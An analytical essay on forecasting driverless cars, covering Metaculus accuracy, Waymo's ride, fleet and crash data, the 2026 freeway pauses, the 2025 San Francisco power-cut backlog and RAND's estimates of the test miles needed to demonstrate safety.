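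Forecasting websites avoid some of these problems by writing down the test in advance and scoring everyone who takes part. On Metaculus, one of the largest, users give probabilities for thousands of questions, and the site gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. It compared Metaculus with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far:

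P(next time) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Metaculus beat a rule based on how often the event had happened in the past by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on AI questions. Its users therefore had skill at forecasting AI, but less than on other subjects. The AI questions may have been harder, and there were only 56 of them.

Fixed tests can still combine very different abilities. One popular Metaculus question on general AI requires a system to answer expert questions in any subject, pass programming interviews and assemble a Lego set. A system could meet the first two conditions years before the third, and the question would stay open until it could also do the physical assembly.

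In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 for charity on self-driving cars. Carmack bet that Level 5 cars, which can drive themselves anywhere and in any weather, would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by January 1, 2030, and Atwood bet that they would not. Brooks noted in January 2026 that nobody was claiming to have reached Level 5, so Atwood is well placed to win.

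Because the two men agreed on a definition beforehand, Waymo's success cannot cause the kind of argument that Brooks's list did. Waymo's cars are Level 4, which doesn't meet the definition, whether or not they use remote assistance. But the definition is far stricter than the test most passengers would apply. A company could run driverless taxis in every large US city by 2030, and Carmack would still lose if the taxis stayed off the road in heavy snow.

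### What the better forecasts had in common

The better forecasts described separate stages of the same technology. Brooks gave one date for a limited taxi service in one city, another for ten cities and another for fifty. Executives usually gave a single date for self-driving cars, which could refer to anything from a trial to a mass-market product. Because Brooks specified the place and scale, readers can see that he predicted the first flexible service too late but was about right on its spread.

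Forecasters also seem to do better when they can extend a series of numbers. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), the policy researcher Miles Brundage gave himself a Brier score of 0.22 and found he had been most accurate in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from data. He did worse when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters as a group were about right on AI benchmark scores for 2025 but underestimated revenue growth. However, the programming panel's error shows that forecasters can misjudge benchmarks too.

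A precise definition makes a forecast easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. The survey defined publishable mathematics precisely, and the forecast was still off by about 33 years. Only 31 people answered that question in 2016, but a larger group did not fix the error. In 2023, with about 250 estimates per task, researchers still placed the milestone in the 2040s.

This is a very small sample for drawing rules about good forecasting. Brooks is one person, and only three of his five predictions about driverless taxis are due or close to it. The Carmack and Atwood bet is still open. Many of the 32 survey tasks depended on the same advances, and ChatGPT alone met five of them at once, so they amount to fewer than 32 independent tests.

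## Operating records of driverless taxis and trucks

In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, became the first passenger to travel alone in a self-driving car on public roads, riding through Austin, Texas, in a Google prototype with no steering wheel. Google's project became Waymo a year later, and in December 2018 it began charging for rides near Phoenix, with safety drivers in the cars. In 2020, five years after Mahan's ride, Waymo opened a paid driverless service there to the public, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

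To sell driverless rides in California, a company needs approval from two regulators. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where cars may run without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. GM's subsidiary Cruise was the first company to get both approvals. The CPUC gave it a pilot permit in June 2021 and a full driverless permit in June 2022. Cruise sold 2,783 driverless rides between September and November 2022, according to a Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. Waymo now provides that many rides in California about every 80 minutes.

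In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission fully approved Waymo's and Cruise's services in San Francisco, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. On October 2 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, partly because it thought the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped driverless rides everywhere, and GM stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

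### Waymo's rides, cars and cities

Waymo accounts for nearly all the growth in US driverless rides since then. It reports its ride totals irregularly and in round numbers. The totals below come from Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo hits 100K*, and FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI. The August 2025 row gives the count Brooks cited.

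| Date | Paid rides a week | Vehicles | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | – | – |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | – | – |
| August 2025 | – | about 1,800 | 5 |
| February 2026 | over 400,000 | – | – |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | – | about 10 |
| June 2026 | – | 3,871 | – |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" | 4,488 | 15 |

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, doubling every six or seven months. Waymo has not announced a higher weekly figure since. Its parent company, Alphabet, left the number out of its July and October results calls, though it had reported the number regularly while rides were growing fast.

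The fleet counts are more reliable than the ride totals because they come from safety recalls, which Waymo must file with the federal government. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the November recall covered every driverless car Waymo had.

The number of cities served depends on how they are counted. On September 1, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) described the same service as covering 13 metropolitan areas, 14 cities, or 15 cities if San José is counted separately from San Francisco. Fleets ranged from a few dozen cars each in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to over 900 in Los Angeles and over 1,200 in San Francisco. A city can therefore count as served even if most of its residents have little chance of getting a ride.

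### California's figures for the third quarter of 2026

California has the best public data, because the CPUC makes companies file verified reports every quarter. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed Waymo's filing for July to September. Waymo provided 1,528,823 rides in September, its busiest month in the state and 50 percent more than a year earlier. The quarter as a whole was weaker. The second-quarter figures below for rides, miles and collision rate are calculated from Hubbard's percentage changes.

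| Waymo in California | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average distance with a rider | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions | 291 | 201 |
| Collisions per million miles | about 10 | 6.0 |

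Ride totals measure how much people use the service, but not whether they use it instead of a human driver, a bus or their own car. They also show growth has slowed. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 3.9 million requested trips in the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo completed 95.5 percent, or about 3.7 million. The total nine months later was about 10 percent higher.

The share of miles driven without a rider is mainly a measure of cost. It includes cars on their way to a pick-up and cars with no ride assigned. Driving with no ride assigned rose by 50 percent in one quarter. Hubbard suggests that Waymo added cars faster than customers, or was moving them into new territory. The data don't show which explanation is right, because Waymo withholds most of the detail as confidential. *Millions of Trips, ‘Waymo’ Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) relies on the few monthly totals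 that the company leaves unredacted. Miles are a poor substitute for rides in forecasting. Waymo drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the previous quarter but provided 3 percent fewer rides.

There were 161,824 remote assistance stops in the quarter, in which a distant worker helped a stopped car. That is about one every 206 miles, or four per hundred rides. This doesn't refute Brooks's belief that remote staff step in every few miles, because the count leaves out questions that staff answer while the car keeps moving. But the count may overstate how much help the cars need. Waymo argued in a filing to the CPUC that a stop with remote assistance does not prove that the help was necessary.

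The rate of stops did not change between the two quarters, so the need for remote staff grew as fast as the mileage. If the California rate holds elsewhere, Waymo's cars nationwide now make about 175 such stops an hour.

Waymo's collision rate, 6.0 per million miles, was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the CPUC has published data in this form. The rate per ride also fell, so the extra driving without passengers does not explain the improvement. The CPUC counts any contact, however slight, including contact that another driver caused, so its data are useful for tracking Waymo over time but almost useless for comparing it with human drivers. US drivers have about two police-reported crashes per million miles, but that figure leaves out many minor collisions because most drivers don't call the police about a scraped bumper.

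The filing also lists 6,298 census tracts (small areas that the US census uses) in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. The increase came after the California Public Utilities Commission approved Waymo's expansion in Northern and Southern California on August 14 (CPUC, 2026). The list shows where Waymo has permission to operate, but Waymo withholds the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how many of the new tracts have had a ride.

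### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo's own researchers have made the most detailed comparison with human drivers. They divide the number of crashes that Waymo must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They then compare this rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities, weighted towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Release notes from Waymo (2025) list downloadable files of the miles, crashes and human benchmarks, so outsiders can check much of the calculation.

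In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, published a study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By December 2025 the company was reporting a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes (*Delivering more for our riders in a year of incredible growth*, 2025).

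The evidence that Waymo's cars seriously injure fewer people per mile on city streets than human drivers do seems strong. Waymo made the comparison itself, which is a reason for suspicion, and the human benchmark involves judgement because people fail to report many minor crashes. But serious injuries are much harder to miss, and the difference in their rates is so large that a modest error in the benchmark would not remove it.

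The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo's cars had driven 171 million miles by the end of 2025, according to Oh. At the rate Brin gave in 2012, about one death per 75 million miles, human drivers would have had two or three fatal accidents over that distance, which is too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse than they are at avoiding them.

The comparison also leaves out dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, according to another Verge article copied on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The federal data rarely include such delays, or cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo software update failed to fix the school bus problem, since most of the violations came after Waymo installed it, according to Claims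 Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### The freeway pauses of 2026

Waymo stopped using freeways twice in 2026. In May it halted freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami after several cars drove into construction zones. It was also working on how its cars dealt with flooded roads (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*). In June it recalled more than 3,800 cars because the software might drive them into closed freeway sections at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Freeway rides resumed gradually from the end of July.

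The fix lasted only until early November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. On November 11 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The ban remains in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the fault.

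Although the order applied only in California, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide within a week. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Two days later it filed the recalls that covered its whole fleet. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the first, which concerned closed freeway lanes. It had already updated its software to address the second, which concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police directing traffic by hand. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents.

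Waymo probably lost some customers because of the first pause in freeway service. Its California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then rose to 357,000 in September after freeway service partly resumed. But summer demand may have been weak for other reasons, and average trips got longer even before freeway service had fully returned.

The pauses show that an operating domain can shrink, so a forecast's score can depend on the date it is checked. A forecast of driverless freeway rides in five US areas by the end of 2026 would have been correct on November 1 but no longer correct on December 1.

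### Waymo's target of a million rides a week

Waymo wrote in December 2025 that it was "on a path" to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In February 2026 its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, went further and said the company would pass a million paid rides a week in the US by then (Claims Journal, 2026). Her forecast has a clear event, a number and a date, but no probability. The deadline is less than four weeks away.

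The newest official figure, "over half a million", is from November 17. The California filing allows a better estimate. San Francisco and Los Angeles had at least 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,800 cars in September, or about 55 percent. If cars in other states were as busy as those in California, the national total would be

357,000 / 0.55 ≈ 650,000 rides a week

This is more likely to be too high than too low, because cars in newly opened cities probably carry fewer passengers. Herger estimates about 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, which is close to the target. But that estimate assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco area alone, and the CPUC data show fewer than 1.3 million a month for all of California in July and August.

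Waymo would therefore need to increase its rides by more than half from September to the end of the year, without freeways. FutureSearch expects Alphabet to report about 650,000 rides in early 2027 and gives about a 10 percent chance that it will report more than 880,000.

| Target | Newest figure | Growth still needed | Provisional score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million paid rides a week by end of 2026 | Over 500,000; perhaps 650,000 | At least 50% in a month | Very likely missed |
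| 8,000 vehicles by end of 2026 | 4,488 | About 585 a week | Almost certainly missed |
| 20,000 vehicles by end of 2027 | 4,488 | About 270 a week | Not due; doubtful |

Waymo could still reach a million rides only slightly late. If it returned to its 2024 and 2025 pace, it would grow from 650,000 to a million in about four months, by January 2027. At California's recent growth rate of 50 percent a year, it would take until autumn 2027.

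The fleet plans look harder to meet. Between the June and November recalls, Waymo added 617 cars, or about 28 a week. It would have to add cars about twenty times as fast to reach 8,000 by the end of December, and nearly ten times as fast to reach 20,000 a year later. Reaching 20,000 is not impossible, because Hyundai plans to build "tens of thousands" of cars for Waymo, according to Stumpf. Both fleet numbers came from unnamed people familiar with the plans, so missing them would count less against Waymo than missing its public target for rides.

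### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Other companies' totals are harder to compare because some include vehicles with a person at the wheel. The figures for the Chinese companies and trucks are from late 2025 and January 2026, so they probably understate current operations.

| Operator | Size | Is a staff member aboard? |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 vehicles | No |
| Tesla in Austin | Part of a national count of about 1,300 | Apparently not since August 2026 |
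| Tesla in California | No official count | Yes, a driver |
| Zoox | Permission to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year | No |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | 250,000 driverless rides a week | No, on the rides it counts as fully driverless |
| Pony.ai | 961 vehicles | No in its driverless service areas |
| Aurora trucks | 250,000 driverless miles | An observer on most trips |

Tesla runs its California service under the same kind of permit as a limousine company. A CPUC official said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. The permit exempts Tesla from the quarterly reports that Waymo must file, so outsiders have no official record of how often Tesla's drivers take over. If the crowd-sourced count of 1,300 includes the California cars, which have drivers, Tesla has fewer than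 1,300 driverless cars.

Amazon's Zoox uses a vehicle with no steering wheel or pedals, so it needed an exemption from federal safety rules, which it received on July 30, 2026. It has since begun charging for rides in Las Vegas, the only city where it has reached deployment. Its San Francisco rides are still free because it has no permit to charge for them in California.

Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service provided 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week that October, roughly the weekly number Waymo was reporting in the spring of that year. These are company figures, and no Chinese regulator publishes anything like California's data on collisions and remote help. Pony.ai, a smaller rival, planned to have more than 3,000 vehicles by the end of 2026.

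### Driverless trucks

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston on May 1, 2025, with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in that seat at the request of Paccar, which made the trucks. Aurora said the observer did not drive, and counted the trips as driverless. They do not count as deployment, because someone was standing by in the cab.

Driverless trucking was tiny in scale by any definition of "driverless". By January 2026 Aurora had completed about 250,000 driverless miles, roughly the distance two or three long-haul drivers cover in a year. A rival, Kodiak, had about ten trucks running with nobody in the cab, but they used private roads serving oil fields in West Texas, where there is little other traffic. Forecasts that truck drivers would lose their jobs in the 2020s depended on trucks crossing whole states by motorway with nobody inside. These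 early services give little evidence about how quickly that could spread.

### The driverless share of US travel

No agency publishes a count of US ride-hailing trips, but Lyft's results allow a rough estimate. Lyft reported 828 million rides in 2024, nearly all in the United States, and usually has somewhat under a third of the market. That implies about 3 billion US trips a year. Taking 600,000 as Waymo's weekly total, a middle estimate, its share is

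(600,000 × 52) / 3 billion ≈ 1%

Using 500,000 instead gives a share of 0.9 percent, and using 650,000 gives 1.1 percent. The market has probably grown since 2024, which would make the share a little smaller. Tesla and Zoox are too small to change the share much.

For all driving, the starting point is FutureSearch's figure of 6 million driverless Waymo miles a week in late November. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is

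(6 million × 52) / 3 trillion ≈ 0.01%

Driverless taxis account for about one in every 10,000 miles driven in the country, and almost half of those miles may have no passenger. Their share of all driving is about a hundred times smaller than their share of ride-hailing because people do most of their driving in their own cars. Even a company that replaced every Uber and Lyft driver in the country would account for only a small percentage of traffic.

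These newer figures also show that Kothari's total of just over 200 million miles for August 2026 was out of date. Waymo had passed 171 million by the end of 2025 and drove about 50 million more in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Even from a rate of 312 million miles a year, including empty ones, driverless travel would have to grow about 9,000-fold in four years to meet RethinkX's forecast of 95 percent of passenger miles by 2030.

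## Why demonstrations came years before deployment

Driverless taxis now cover about one in every 10,000 miles that Americans drive, nineteen years after robot cars first drove among other traffic in a race. The early demonstrations were real achievements, but their organizers chose conditions that left out much of what makes ordinary driving hard.

### What the demonstrations left out

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. The best vehicle covered 7.4 miles of the 142-mile course. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a second, 132-mile course. Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* quotes DARPA's director, who wanted to "take the technical excuse off the table" and did not expect a vehicle the military could put straight into production.

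The 2005 rules excluded moving obstacles from the course. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave each team a file of 2,935 GPS points, one every 237 feet on average, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. Carnegie Mellon University's team then had 13 people edit the route using satellite images, along with laser scans from nearly 3,000 miles of reconnaissance driving. Humans therefore made many of the driving decisions before the vehicles set off.

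DARPA added traffic to its race in 2007. Eleven finalists shared the roads of a closed former air force base with one another and 50 human-driven cars, at up to 30 mph. Six finished, three of them with some human intervention. Urmson, Baker and colleagues built the winner, Boss, at Carnegie Mellon and described it in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009). Boss fell back on its error recovery system 17 times in 52 miles. Twice it made an unnecessary U-turn after its software wrongly registered a clear lane as blocked. The team thought the remaining question was "when and where can I get one?", even though they pointed out that the race had no pedestrians, traffic lights, hostile drivers or bumper-to-bumper traffic.

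In 2009, Google's founders asked their new self-driving team to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without human intervention. The team finished the last one in mid-2010, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). Completing a route is weaker evidence of reliability if the team can keep trying until it succeeds. A car that needs help once every 100 miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing such a route, so it would need about three attempts on average.

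eWeek's *Google Experimental Self-driving Cars Logged 140K Miles* reported that in Google's other road tests, a trained operator sat at the wheel and an engineer watched the software from the passenger seat. Sebastian Thrun, who started the project, said deployment was more than eight years away, according to Tobe (2010), in *Google’ Self-Driving Cars Have Racked Up 140,000 Driverless Miles on California Roads*. His forecast was right, since Waymo opened its driverless service to the public ten years later.

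Steve Mahan's ride in Austin on October 20, 2015 was the most realistic of these demonstrations. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) describes an ordinary street with everyday traffic, including a school bus and a pedestrian with a stroller. The car had no test driver, but the morning was sunny and the car could not go faster than 25 mph. Mahan's two earlier rides were more protected, one in 2012 with a test driver and a police escort and one in 2014 in a closed car park. Twenty months after the Austin ride, Waymo's *From post-it note to prototype* (2017) still called it the "first and only truly self-driving ride on public roads". Waymo did not open a service in Austin until 2025.

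### Failures too rare for a demonstration to reveal

A car that handles 99.9 percent of miles without a failure fails once every thousand miles on average. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which is 95 percent for the 52 miles of the 2007 race and 90 percent for one of Google's 100-mile routes, so spectators would probably see a perfect drive. If a fleet of these cars drove 6 million miles a week, as Waymo's fleet does now, it would fail about 6,000 times a week.

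Human drivers set a high standard because they have few serious crashes per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, put the US rates at 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or about one death every 92 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock worked out how far driverless cars must go without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. If F is the death rate per mile, the chance of getting through any one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of getting through n miles is Rⁿ. Suppose the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers. To have 95 percent confidence (C = 0.95), n must be so large that such cars would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record:

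Rⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answer. The table applies the formula to all three rates. The last column uses Kalra and Paddock's imaginary test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
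|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | About 9 weeks |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | About 4 weeks |

These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. One death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of just showing that it is below the human rate, would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars.

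Critics have raised two objections to the calculation, but neither shortens the distance enough for a test fleet to drive it. Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people, and gets 291 million miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the estimates in the billions rely on a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. That is fair in general, but Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million without a bell curve, and the inaccuracy matters little for an estimate based on 96 deaths.

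The RAND figure can't directly explain the delay, though, because Waymo did not wait to reach it. The company announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel in early 2023, more than two years after it opened its Phoenix service to the public. It therefore launched with less than half a percent of the 275 million miles and must have relied on other evidence. By the end of June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles, still slightly short of RAND's figure.

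### What simulation and injury data change

By October 2016 Google's software was driving more than 3 million simulated miles a day, while its cars had driven 2 million miles on real roads in seven years, according to Fortune (2016). At 3 million miles a day, a simulator covers 275 million miles in about three months. But simulated miles are not equivalent to real ones, because a simulator contains only the situations that engineers recorded or thought of, and simulated pedestrians may not behave like real people.

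Simulation helps more with testing whether a car can handle known dangers. Road tests mostly measure how a car handles uneventful driving, since dangerous moments are rare. In simulation, engineers can recreate a dangerous moment and run the software through it thousands of times. Waymo (2023) cites reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance alongside its road record. Such tests can't show how many dangers remain unknown.

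Injury rates can show whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers about 70 times sooner than death rates can. Waymo estimates that over 271.3 million miles, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The published figures imply about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

It is less certain that deaths have fallen by the same proportion. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes varies by type, from 96 percent for collisions between vehicles at intersections to 48 percent for rear-end collisions, so the reduction in deaths depends on which kinds of crash kill people. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, and its cars probably could not have avoided some of the rear-end collisions. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars had trouble with construction zones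 in 2026.

### Extending the operating domain

Developers whose car drives well in one place still have to show that it can drive elsewhere. In 2014 Chris Urmson, by then head of Google's project, said that a mile of city driving was much more complex than a mile of freeway driving (Weiss, 2014, *Google Self-Driving Cars Now Focusing on Learning Big City Driving*). Cities also differ. In Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers had 6.7 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and just under 2 in Phoenix.

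Companies therefore start again, at least partly, in each new area. According to Brooks, Waymo drove its cars between San Francisco and San José with humans at the wheel through much of 2025 before it ran them driverless along the whole corridor that November. Weather also restricts service. Cruise used to stop its early San Francisco service at a hint of fog, which is common there.

However, Waymo's crash rates suggest that most of what its cars can do carries over from one city to another. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix, while human drivers' rates differed far more between the two cities. Waymo also added cities much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. Extending the operating domain slows a service's growth, but the delay for each new city seems to be shrinking.

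### Staff, vehicles, permits and trust

A human taxi driver also cleans and refuels the car, shuts doors that passengers leave open and decides what to do when a road is blocked. A driverless service has to hire other people for all of this. Brooks lists remote staff, depot workers who clean the cars and plug them in, and gig workers who earn around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door. These costs do not stop a company from opening a small service, but they can make a large one unprofitable. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether the business makes money.

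Vehicle cost is easier to document for the early years than for recent ones. In 2005 a long-range laser scanner cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000, and some race vehicles carried several. The car that Mahan rode in was hand-built, and Google never meant to mass-produce it. But by 2017 Waymo had an initial fleet of 600 Chrysler minivans, so a shortage of vehicles can hardly explain why its public driverless service didn't start until three years later.

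Permits delayed some services, especially in California. A company's fleet must gain experience on Californian roads before it can carry passengers in the state's pilot programme. Local opposition can add uncertainty, as when three San Francisco agencies asked the state to reconsider Waymo's commercial permit because it set no limit on area, hours or fleet size. Yet Texas has comparatively few restrictions, and the first service in Austin still began ten years after the first ride there.

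Liability may also have delayed deployment, but there is less evidence for this. With no driver to blame, an injured person would probably sue the company, which gives it a reason to be cautious. Outsiders can't tell how many launches companies postponed for that reason.

Accidents can damage public trust quickly, as Cruise's collapse after one crash showed, but the damage does not always spread to other companies. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Uber stopped its road tests for months, but Waymo began charging for rides in the same state that December. Some opposition is also about jobs. When San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026, union workers and ride-hail drivers rallied outside over safety and job losses, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

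### The San Francisco power cut

The supervisors held that hearing because of a fault that testing a single car would not have revealed. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

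A single car at a dark traffic light would pass this test easily: it would stop, get an answer within moments and drive on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the procedure had also worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that some traffic lights failed as early as noon that day, but that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and responses slowed, which left some cars waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

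Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. In its summary of the hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly counts stops as cars and refers to "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis". SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, and that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

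A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a queue forms. Suppose 829 cars each send one request an hour, each request takes a minute to answer, and 20 people are on duty. The staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so they keep up. If every car starts sending two requests an hour, 1,658 arrive, and the backlog grows by 458 every hour. The real situation was probably worse, because stopped cars block others. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may require moving particular cars first.

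A company can avoid a backlog as its fleet grows by hiring staff in proportion. But while a company with a dozen test cars can afford a helper for each one, a company with thousands has to share each helper among many cars to save money. That works as long as the cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes them need it at once. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars.

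The same overload affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The software also contributed, though. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during early deployment and had not adapted them to its larger fleet. It can now tell its cars when a whole area has lost power, so that they cross dark intersections without asking for confirmation. It has also set up alerts for sudden increases in requests.

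These changes address the fault Waymo found, but an earthquake could cut the mobile network as well as the power, and cars could not then reach remote staff at all. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

### How much each cause explains

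The delay had two stages, probably with different main causes. Between the Austin ride in 2015 and the Phoenix opening in 2020, the main cause seems to have been rare failures. Waymo had money from Google, hundreds of minivans and a state that allowed it to operate. It still kept test drivers in its cars, most plausibly because it did not yet trust the cars without them. It drove another million miles with test drivers in the year or so after the Austin ride.

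After 2020 the question was how fast a working service could grow. That probably depended most on extending the operating domain and paying for staff and vehicles. Permits were also important in California. Loss of trust was decisive for Cruise but mattered much less for Waymo.

The evidence for this ranking is thin because it comes largely from one company, and companies rarely publish their reasons for postponing a launch. The causes also overlap. Waymo needs remote staff partly because its cars still can't handle some rare situations, and regulators require permits partly because nobody could prove in advance that the cars were safe. A company with cheaper cars might have driven more miles and found the rare failures sooner.

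### The case for better learning methods

Another explanation is that no amount of testing would have made the cars of the 2000s good enough to deploy, and that better machine learning later made deployment possible. Urmson and colleagues, who built Boss, expected something like this in 2009. They wrote that machine learning and other AI techniques would be the best way to deal with many of the remaining problems, because the models were too complicated to write by hand.

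Much of Boss's behaviour came from rules that people had written. If it reached an intersection and no other car moved, it waited ten seconds and then went. If it had not moved a metre in five minutes, it made a small random movement to try to get unstuck. Engineers can add a rule for each new problem, but on real streets new problems arise faster than anyone can write rules for them. A system that learns from examples may handle a case that nobody anticipated.

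The timing fits this view, because deep learning transformed computer vision in about 2012, after the DARPA races and before any driverless service. Tesla's recent progress also gives the view some support, since the company went from its first rides without a supervisor to an apparently unsupervised Austin fleet in about seven months. However, Tesla's customers had by then supervised its software on public roads for years.

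Learning and testing are hard to treat as rival explanations for the delay, because learning systems need examples of rare situations and road testing is one of the main ways to collect them. Better software also still has to be proven safe. Kalra and Paddock note that the safer the cars become, the harder it is to measure their safety, because there are fewer failures to count. Better driving software also would not have fixed the problem of unanswered calls to Waymo's phone line in December 2025.

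Developers probably needed better learning methods to make failures rare enough, and they needed testing to find out whether they had succeeded. If learning was the larger obstacle, a newcomer with the best current methods should be able to go from a first demonstration to a large service in a year or two, but no company has clearly done that yet.

### When to expect a long gap

Three conditions made the gap long for cars, and a technology that meets all of them is likely to have a long one too.

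- **Errors are costly.** The distance needed for proof is about 3 divided by the failure rate that people will accept. If they will accept one failure in a hundred, 300 clean trials are enough. If they will accept only one in 100 million, the number is 300 million.
- **Rare cases are many.** If a task has only a few dozen variations, engineers can test them all in a laboratory. Streets have no such list, so some failures appear only after millions of miles or, like the backlog in San Francisco, only in a large fleet.
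- **A human cannot cheaply check the output.** A safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, so checking the car costs about as much as driving it. The company saves almost nothing until the person leaves.

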